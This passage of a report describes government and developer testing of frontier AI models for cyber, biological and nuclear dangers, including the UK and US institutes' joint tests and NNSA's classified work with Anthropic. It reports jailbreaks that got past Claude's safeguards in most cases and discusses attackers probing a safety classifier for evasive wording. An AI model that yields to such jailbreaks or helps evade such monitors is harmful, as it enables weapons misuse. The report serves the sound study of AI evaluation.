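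Developers had practical reasons to run the tests themselves. Biologists did not necessarily know how to get the best results from an LLM, and Anthropic estimated that they and LLM experts would need to spend more than 100 hours working closely with a model to learn what it could do in one field. OpenAI's experts struggled with the version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so OpenAI concentrated on versions they could use. Mouton and colleagues, who worked outside the companies, agreed that the companies had much of the specialised knowledge needed for such assessments.

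Speed was another reason. OpenAI changed GPT-4 while the experts were testing it, used their prompts to train it to refuse harmful requests, and then ran further rounds of testing. An outside body that receives only a finished model cannot work this way. Ee and colleagues also wanted developers to carry most of the responsibility for safety and to start early, because problems are harder and more expensive to fix at the end. They still wanted outsiders to check the developers' claims.

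The argument from access is weaker, because much of the developer's advantage comes from its own decisions about what to share. A developer's own staff can query a model as often as they like, while commercial services usually limit how many requests an outsider can make. But Ee and colleagues note that a company can lift those limits for outside testers. It can also let them fine-tune the model and test the final version, which the Alignment Research Center could not do.

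A developer can test its own model quickly and knows it well. These are good reasons for it to run tests, but much weaker reasons for it to make the final decision about what the results mean or what the public learns. Anthropic seems to have partly accepted this in 2023, when it called for new, impartial third parties to conduct national-security evaluations.

Developers nevertheless kept hiring specialist firms. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), for example, describes how Amazon hired Nemesys Insights to test its models for radiological and nuclear dangers. Private experts can do a lot with open sources, and nobody in RAND's study needed a security clearance or used classified information. The rules on Restricted Data limit that approach much more for nuclear weapons.

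## November 2023 to 2024: government institutes begin testing unreleased models

In 2023, developers tested their models mostly inside their own companies, and nobody outside could verify the results, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each founded a civilian institute to run its own tests, including tests of unreleased models.

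### Two institutes that could not demand a model

The UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from his technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The government planned to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

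Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) on 1 November. It was part of NIST, which has no power to regulate AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes both institutes, and a similar body in Singapore, as attempts to learn about AI risks quickly.

Neither institute could make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The UK government said its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It also acknowledged that the institute's tests would depend on access to the companies' systems.

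Much of the UK AI Safety Institute's early work came from private partners, although the government claimed that only governments could run national-security tests because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that the institute had 22 partner organisations and about two dozen researchers of its own by February 2024. Trail of Bits, a security firm, divided a cyberattack into small tasks and judged how well models did each one. With Faculty AI, another company, the institute found that basic prompts could get past a model's safeguards immediately. The government's claim is true of some tests, but neither of these projects seems to have required state secrets. The government also mentioned independence from commercial pressure, which was a better argument for a public institute at this stage.

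In an early assessment, Trail of Bits concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of hacking tasks, but the assessment relied on expert judgement and had no comparison group working without a model. The institute's own staff gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute's first list of misuse priorities covered chemical and biological dangers and cyberattacks, but not nuclear weapons.

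UK AISI kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests, and planned to publish only some of its results. It did not have enough staff to test every model, so it chose the ones likely to be most dangerous, using clues such as the computing power used to train them.

### What the companies had promised

On 2 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together on safety testing. In a press release, the UK government described the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

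Accounts differ on what the companies had promised. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving UK AISI their latest models before release. The government's more cautious founding paper recorded a pledge of "priority access" for the old taskforce and said ministers would seek access for the new institute too. A company could give priority access to a model already on sale, so this wording did not clearly promise a test before release.

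The companies risked little by cooperating, because the institutes could not block a release and would keep many of their findings private. A company also got a second opinion from people who could consult intelligence and defence specialists, and it could tell customers that a government had tested its model. Competition law limits what rival companies can tell each other about dangers, and the UK government offered its institute as an intermediary.

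Voluntary testing may also have looked preferable to regulation. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported during the summit that the EU expected to pass a binding AI law by the end of the year, while Sunak argued that countries should not rush to regulate.

### The access dispute and the first results

In early 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun testing advanced models before release, but did not name them. That April, the news outlet Politico reported that most leading companies had not given the institute this access. According to Politico's sources, OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models that the institute had not tested, and Anthropic had already done so in March. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to a pre-release test.

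Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Companies also worried that if they agreed to a British test, other countries would demand their own. Both accounts could be true, because the institute needed only one cooperative company to say that it had begun testing. But the reports showed how little a government could do when a company endorsed testing in public and then did not supply a model.

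The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) published its first technical results on 20 May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The results did not settle the dispute, because they came from tests in April on publicly available models, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Some solved hacking challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Basic jailbreaks worked on every model tested. Governments learned something about the general state of the technology, but the institute did not name the models, so readers could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

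Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let UK AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and UK AISI shared its results with US AISI. An online commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's wording that this access was shallow, but the inference is weak because it rests on what Anthropic did not mention.

In August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered testing before and after release. The institute's successor later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By October the UK AI Safety Institute said it had carried out several pre-deployment tests and had begun testing jointly with the Americans.

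### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results. They gave the developers their initial findings before each release and published technical reports afterwards. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model. Newer models have since surpassed both, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

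Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institutes included the last subject partly because a model that cannot carry out an attack itself might help someone build one that can. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their time with Claude only as "a limited period of access", and use the same words for o1. Because they don't give the number of days, outsiders cannot easily judge how thoroughly they could have searched for dangerous abilities. The institutes tried the tests on practice tasks, read the results, corrected faults in their prompts and software, and then ran the full set.

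The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received did not yet have all the safeguards planned for the public product. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but they warned that a version that used tools better might score higher.

The table shows each model's score, followed in brackets by the best score among the older models that the institutes tested for comparison.

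| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking tasks for technical non-experts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: hacking tasks for cybersecurity apprentices | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| US: improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
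| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The o1 report gives two figures for the apprentice tasks, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results, and o1 is not ahead of Claude on either figure.

In the hacking challenges, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. It had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Counting one success in ten as a pass is reasonable where an attacker can tell at once whether an attack has worked and can easily try again.

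Some of the differences between models are only one task. UK AISI's Claude test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so scores of 36% and 29% mean that the models solved five and four tasks. On the 40 US challenges, scores of 32.5% and 35% mean 13 and 14 solved. When US AISI tested the same Claude model again for the o1 report, the model scored 35% on the same challenges. o1 showed the clearest gain, solving 18 challenges (45%), including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models solved.

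### Where specialist knowledge came in

UK AISI's hacking tests drew more on specialists than the American ones did. Experts inside and outside the institute had privately written 32 of the 47 challenges, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Testers also worked with Claude on a few challenges it had failed alone, to find out how much human help it needed. On one hard challenge, Claude found two of the three weaknesses but did not get past the third, even with hints. On another, it failed to write a working attack even after the testers gave it the right strategy and some of the code.

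In testing o1, US AISI asked experts from CISA and the NSA to read records of the model's attempts. They commented on how realistic the challenges were and how the model's strengths might carry over to real attacks. People who track real attackers were well placed to judge this, and it could not be determined from a score. But the published results are success rates, so readers cannot tell what the experts concluded.

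The cyber tests were also too easy to show much about how models would help the most serious attackers. UK AISI's difficulty scale goes up to the skills of a well-resourced state, but the institute had no tasks at its two state levels and few above the apprentice level. It noted that state-level tasks are inherently difficult to automate because state attackers are sophisticated and well resourced. The tests could therefore show whether a model might replace a beginner, but not whether it would speed up an intelligence service's work.

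The published biology tests depended even less on government knowledge. US AISI used parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and compared the models with experts with doctorates. Claude did worse than the experts on laboratory procedures, DNA cloning and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use biology software. o1 approached the experts' level on sequences. Most models did worse when US AISI removed the multiple-choice options from some questions, which suggests that they had partly relied on eliminating wrong answers.

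US AISI acknowledged that none of this directly tested knowledge of biological weapons. Any university laboratory could have run the same questions. UK AISI also tested both models for biological dangers but withheld its findings. The institutes may have learned much more about these dangers than they published.

### Safeguards that failed, and a release that went ahead

The most worrying results concerned Claude's safeguards. UK AISI reused a jailbreak that it had developed against the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. The jailbreak barely lowered the model's score on difficult science questions, from 60.6% to 60.1%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. US AISI got past them in most cases with jailbreaks that were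 already public.

Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released the model. The release may have been reasonable, because the institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and the capability tests had not shown that the model could help a skilled attacker much. But Anthropic alone made the decision. It had also run its own tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the joint test as part of its work with outside experts. UK AISI had similarly described its own role as "a secondary check".

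The institutes warned against reading the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. They spent much less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost, so a better-funded user might get more out of the models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary and says that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions. Both institutes wanted future tests to include uplift trials with people.

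### The American division of labour

US AISI was one of several federal bodies involved in testing. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris announced the institute. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers of the largest models report their own red-teaming results. The main threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than any developer was then known to have used. Biden also told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, and the Energy Department to develop ways of testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. The order gave no agency a general right to test a company's model before release.

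In the National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, Biden divided the testing among agencies. US AISI became the companies' main contact and was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The NSA was to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to handle nuclear and radiological testing, mainly through NNSA, which had already begun such work. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and US AISI had to produce a joint plan for classified chemical and biological tests.

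The division of testing depended on how secret the work was as well as on its subject. To test for cyber dangers, a civilian institute could use public challenges, while the NSA could use its knowledge of real operations. The rules on Restricted Data made tests for nuclear dangers harder to split this way. No agency comparable to the NSA or NNSA existed for chemical and biological weapons, so responsibility for those classified tests remained shared.

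The arrangement needed a way for agencies to work together. On 20 November 2024 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with US AISI in the chair. Its first members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
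- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members were to share experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The taskforce gave its chair access to knowledge that a standards institute did not have, but no power to make companies take part.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement. He did not revoke the AI memorandum that day, but he ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. The AI memorandum appears to have remained formally in force through 2025. Its present status is less clear, and later orders have changed who does the work. TRAINS has continued under Trump, and the institute that chairs it has been renamed CAISI. NIST reported in May 2026 that TRAINS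 had participants from more than ten agencies.

### A government exercise without a published report

While the institutes were preparing to publish their work on Claude, another part of NIST's testing stayed out of public view. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security, on 24–26 October 2024. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it with a US government partner that the paper does not name. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the partner was NIST.

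The organisers recruited the testers through an online contest that was part of a NIST pilot project and open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 contestants tried to make chatbots give harmful food advice, invent travel details or reveal the endings of films. The organisers chose the CAMLIS testers from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked office software and other AI products that four companies had volunteered, looking for six kinds of failure from NIST's list of generative-AI risks. They also judged whether the list was useful for this kind of testing.

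According to WIRED, the testers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and thought some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use. NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was one of several NIST documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

If WIRED's sources were right, the report was not released for political reasons. Secrecy law does not explain the decision, because the exercise tested commercial products and did not test whether they could help with weapons. As a result, developers elsewhere could not learn from the 139 failures, and NIST's critics could not use the testers' objections to press for a better list. A year after the exercise, Kennedy and colleagues published a short account that still called the government partner "undisclosed".

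## 2024 to 2026: nuclear testing on classified systems, and the rules on secrecy

No secrecy law stopped NIST from publishing its CAMLIS report, but when a tester checks whether a chatbot can help design a nuclear weapon, US law may make the chatbot's answers secret, along with the tester's questions and notes. Often only people with a government clearance can say whether the answers are right. Developers have therefore depended on a government agency more for nuclear testing than for any other kind.

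### Information that is secret from the start

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, ordinary classification begins when an authorised official judges that releasing information could damage national security. The official marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage could be. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official cannot use it to classify a private biologist's notebook just because the contents are alarming.

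Information about nuclear weapons is secret without anyone deciding to classify it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Restricted Data is all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It stays secret until the government declassifies it. The government has released most of what a power-station engineer needs, but a new detail about a weapon becomes Restricted Data as soon as somebody writes it down.

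Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic-energy information in the wartime Manhattan Project was "born classified", and that officials gave little thought to principles for releasing it until the war was nearly over. Before the project, American physicists working on fission had voluntarily kept quiet about their work. Congress turned the wartime practice into law in 1946. The 1954 Act added another type of secret, now called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and mostly concerns how the armed forces store and use nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code, officials can move some information back into the Restricted Data category if they judge that national security requires it.

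Restricted Data is a category of information, not a level of classification, as the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data* points out. A document can be Secret and also contain Restricted Data. People and computers approved to handle ordinary secrets are therefore not automatically approved to handle nuclear ones.

Lawyers have long argued about whether the Act covers information that private people work out for themselves. The definition uses the word "all" and makes no exception for such information. According to another encyclopedia entry, *Born secret*, scholars consider the doctrine unique in US law because it can make it a crime to discuss information that is already public, and the Energy Department has called it controversial. The government has gone to court only once to test its power to stop publication. In 1979 it obtained an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned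 to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar material. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) is a book about the case. No higher court ruled on the question, so a company that tests AI models cannot be sure whether the Act covers information it works out for itself.

### How a tester could produce a secret without knowing it

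Suppose a physicist without a clearance asks a model to improve a weapon design, compares its answers with the open literature and saves the conversation. One answer includes a choice of material that real designers keep secret. The model may have inferred it from public physics or guessed. On the broad reading of the Act, the answer contained Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it, and so does the saved file.

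The physicist cannot easily find out, because the government's detailed guides to what is secret are often classified themselves. Cleared officials also generally refuse to confirm or deny public claims about weapons, because confirming a correct one would reveal the secret.

An honest tester is unlikely to go to prison, because the Act's main penalties for passing on Restricted Data apply to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or have reason to believe that they will. But the company may have a file that it cannot lawfully keep on an ordinary server, send to a colleague abroad or publish. This is more likely when the model gives a better answer, so private testers run the greatest legal risk with the most dangerous models.

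OpenAI wrote in its December 2024 system card for o1 that it had tested the model without using classified information or Restricted Data. It said this limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon, and that a comprehensive test would require the Energy Department. OpenAI believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but repeated that it could judge only what it had been able to test.

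Some useful testing was still possible. OpenAI tested o1 with 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert and tacit knowledge. Most of the topics concerned radioactive sources, sabotage and evading detectors. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, came close to the subjects that the Act protects most strictly. A high score would show that a model knows the published material well, but not whether it could go from that material to a working weapon.

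### Clearances, cleared buildings and cleared computers

A security clearance is a government's decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. The Energy Department grants its own clearances for nuclear work, called Q and L, and Q gives wider access. A cleared person must also need the particular information for an assigned task, so a cleared AI engineer may see only what a given test requires.

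A company that wants to hold classified material must also get a clearance for its premises, and the government checks whether foreigners own or influence the company. Staff leave their phones outside and use computers the government has approved for that kind of material.

These rules suit a physicist handling documents much better than they suit a large AI model. A leading model runs on racks of specialised chips, usually in a commercial data centre, and its developer rarely shares copies. NNSA's experts therefore needed a data centre that could run Claude and that the government had already approved for classified information.

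### Why biology and chemistry are different

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry is unclassified. It is in journals, patents and laboratory manuals, or it exists only as the tacit knowledge of people who have done the work. Governments do classify their intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and terrorist groups, and some of their threat assessments. But no law automatically makes a private virologist's discovery secret as soon as it is made.

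Contracts and professional restraint protect most sensitive biological information, as in OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats. Scientists decide among themselves what not to publish, much as fission physicists did before the Manhattan Project. These protections are weaker than a criminal statute, but they let a developer hire outsiders quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude's help with acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, graded the plans.

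Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also reports tests of virology, evasion of DNA-order screening and other biological skills. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would provide the uplift it was concerned about, and released it with stronger safeguards. Outsiders can at least dispute that decision because they know what kind of trial informed it. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons among the subjects evaluated, but not nuclear weapons.

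| Subject | What the US government keeps secret | What protects other dangerous information | What testers without clearances can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Everything about design and manufacture that it has not declassified | Editors' and scientists' judgement about declassified material | Test knowledge of open sources |
| Biology and chemistry | Intelligence about attackers, some threat assessments | Contracts, export controls, professional restraint | Most of the work, including trials with people |
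| Cyberattack | Spy agencies' tools, unpublished flaws, details of government networks | Agreements to fix a flaw before publishing it | Most tests on practice systems |

Cyberattack testing has become more secret since 2024, and the NSA, which built a classified benchmark for it, has taken a key role in the government's 2026 testing programme (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Private testers can still judge most practice attacks for themselves.

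### NNSA tests Claude

Anthropic began working with NNSA in April 2024. The two made this public that November, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA specialists had been testing whether people could use Claude 3 Sonnet to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the government had "unique expertise" for testing some national-security risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, agreed that her agency was uniquely placed to do this testing.

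Amazon had already solved much of the computing problem. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US intelligence agencies formed a partnership with the company in 2013, which led to its cloud storing classified data up to Top Secret. Amazon later invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud division to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that NNSA's test was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment. Scientific American reports a similar first for a different project, in which Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform run by Palantir, a data-analysis company, with approval up to Secret. That project was meant for everyday government work rather than testing.

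On a classified system, testers can put secrets into their questions and compare the answers with secret documents without any of it reaching the developer. An expert can ask about the exact step where a past weapons programme got stuck. A tester on the public service would have to leave that step out or disguise it, and might miss the most important help the model could give.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, a month before the tests began, and it released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so these were not pre-deployment tests. If NNSA had found a serious danger, Anthropic could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model, but people would already have been using it for months.

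Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found. It told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Neither Anthropic nor Axios says how many specialists took part, how many hours they spent, what score would have caused alarm, or whether NNSA had a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

### From a secret test to a public safeguard

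After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that the company could use outside the classified system. NNSA staff had learned which signs distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's technical post, they wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with the company's team. It was probably unclassified but controlled, since Anthropic used it to screen commercial conversations and has not published it.

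Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. NNSA could not share classified examples to test it, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated a larger set, ran it through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. A spokesperson told FedScoop that there were more than 300 invented prompts (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

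Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. By then it was already running the program on a share of Claude's traffic, and it offered to pass the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The headline figure was 96% accuracy. In its technical post the company gave three more exact figures:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts.
- It wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.
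- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, but later corrected this. The 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

The rough makeup of the test set can also be worked out from the three figures. All the errors were misses, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of the prompts. That makes the harmful share 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, which in a set of 300 leaves about 80 harmless prompts. Getting all 80 right is encouraging but does not prove that the classifier never raises false alarms. If its true false-positive rate were 3.6%, it would still classify all 80 correctly about one time in twenty.

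The figures may also overstate how well the classifier works, because Anthropic and NNSA improved it by repeated testing and Anthropic does not say whether it kept back fresh prompts for the final measurement. A classifier usually does better on examples that its developers have used to correct it.

### What happens when real threats are rare

About three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real traffic, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or somebody following the news. A flagged prompt is therefore less likely to be harmful in real traffic than in the test, even if the classifier is just as good.

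If the classifier screened 1,000,000 conversations that touched on nuclear subjects in a month, and 100 of them were harmful, it would catch about 95 and miss about 5 at a detection rate of 94.8%. The number of false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate for real traffic, which nobody outside Anthropic knows.

| False-positive rate (invented, except 0%) | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
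|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in Anthropic's test | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 35,996 | 95 | 0.3% |

If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of conversations that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. In this example, raising detection from 94.8% to 100% would catch five more harmful conversations, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare reviewers about 9,000 false alarms.

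Anthropic reported that, on real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East at a time when nuclear weapons were in the news. A further step corrected these mistakes by summarising several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were about current affairs. If such a step removed 99% of the false alarms in the 1% row and kept every real case, about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 real cases, few enough for a small team to read.

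Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But the company did not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, and professional testers may write more obvious prompts than a patient spy would. A person who finds wording that escapes the classifier can also reuse it, so the miss rate for that person could be much higher than the 5.2% rate on varied prompts.

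### Objections to testing in secret

Sceptics can question whether nuclear weapons needed this effort. The basic physics has been public for decades, and Livermore's newcomers made considerable progress using library materials in the 1960s. Plutonium and enriched uranium are still hard to obtain, and a chatbot cannot supply them. There is also some evidence that ordinary models lack much of the information that matters inside the weapons laboratories. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, said that commercial language models often fall short on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because they have not been trained on the laboratories' data.

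His remark is weak reassurance, because he was talking about how useful the models are to weapons scientists, who work on modern, complicated problems. A country building its first bomb would be content with an old, crude design. The argument about materials applies more strongly to a terrorist group than to a state that already has enrichment plants or reactors but few experienced designers. Good advice could save such a state years. The old physics is public, but a model could still help by finding it, combining it and correcting a user's mistakes. Somebody with secret knowledge has to judge how much the model adds, and may conclude that it adds very little.

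A more damaging objection is that outsiders cannot check the findings. NNSA helped design the classifier and confirmed the labels used to test it, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Neither published the red team's conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence" for high-stakes AI outputs in general.

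Secrecy explains only part of this silence. NNSA could hardly publish a question built around a weapon secret, but it could probably have said how many people took part, what sort of attacker they had in mind and whether they had set a pass mark in advance. It could also have let another cleared group, such as the Energy Department's inspector general or a different laboratory, repeat some of the tests and publish a short verdict. Outsiders would still have to take that verdict on trust, but it would come from people who had not run the original test.

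The partnership could also have taught the company things it should not know. A careful reader can infer from a list of warning signs which subjects the government considers important. A developer could leak the list, and a rival or a foreign spy could try to reconstruct it by probing the classifier. NNSA chose and worded the indicators with this in mind, and the company never needed the secrets behind them. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because even writing about the danger could draw attention to it. This caution also leaves the public with less to check.

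Anthropic also gained commercially, since experience with classified systems helps a company win government work. Sharing the classifier's design with rivals only partly reduces this advantage, because they still have to arrange their own access to classified systems.

The testing also depended on a voluntary partnership, which politics could end for reasons unrelated to safety. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a public quarrel over AI safeguards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a "supply chain risk". *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed out that the dispute could affect NNSA's work with the company. The dispute did not end all cooperation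 on sensitive subjects. By June, intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic on testing classified government systems, according to an official quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026). It is unclear whether NNSA kept testing Claude.

### Testing when each side has secrets

Developers have secrets too, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its safeguards and its users' conversations. They can choose to share most of these. Anthropic gave the American and British government institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. An NNSA scientist cannot choose to share Restricted Data in the same way. Every workable arrangement therefore has to keep the government's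 secrets where the law allows them to be, or use them without revealing them.

Moving the model to a classified system gives the government's experts the most freedom. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 support testing in classified environments by experts from several agencies, and that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also let the government test a model before its release, which NNSA's pilot did not do.

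The main drawbacks of testing on classified systems are the time, money and suitable machines it requires. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA authorised its first cloud for Secret and Restricted Data in mid-2026, again with Amazon. That authorisation covered the whole agency, so NNSA may have approved a single system for a single purpose before then. But Top Secret approval does not automatically cover Restricted Data, and it is unclear whether the specialists who tested Claude in 2024 could type real weapon details into it. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said when the authorisation was announced that the government could no longer live with purchasing cycles of five to seven years. A developer may replace a model within months, so even a much shorter delay can leave experts testing a version that is no longer current.

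The developer also has to trust the government with a copy of its most valuable product. The developer's engineers know best how to get the model to perform well, but they cannot watch the test or read the answers unless they have security clearances.

A few of the developer's engineers could get security clearances and sit beside the weapons experts to help them draw out what the model can do. Some companies already have such people. mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use* quotes OpenAI as saying that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" in its 2026 agreement with the government, though that agreement covers using models, not testing them for nuclear dangers.

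Investigating someone for a high-level clearance often takes many months, longer than developers usually spend on testing before a release. Generally, only US citizens can get one. Leading AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the best person for the job may be ineligible. Companies also can't easily separate their work by nationality, so a restriction on some people can end up shutting out everyone. In a case involving customers rather than clearances, the government told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by disabling both for all its customers, the Associated Press reported.

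Security clearances also create problems for the engineers who hold them. An engineer may learn that a model is good at one particular step but be unable to tell colleagues which step it is. If engineers quietly train the next model to refuse questions about that step, the change may itself hint at the secret. And because the government can withdraw a clearance, an engineer whose job depends on one may hesitate to criticise the agency in public.

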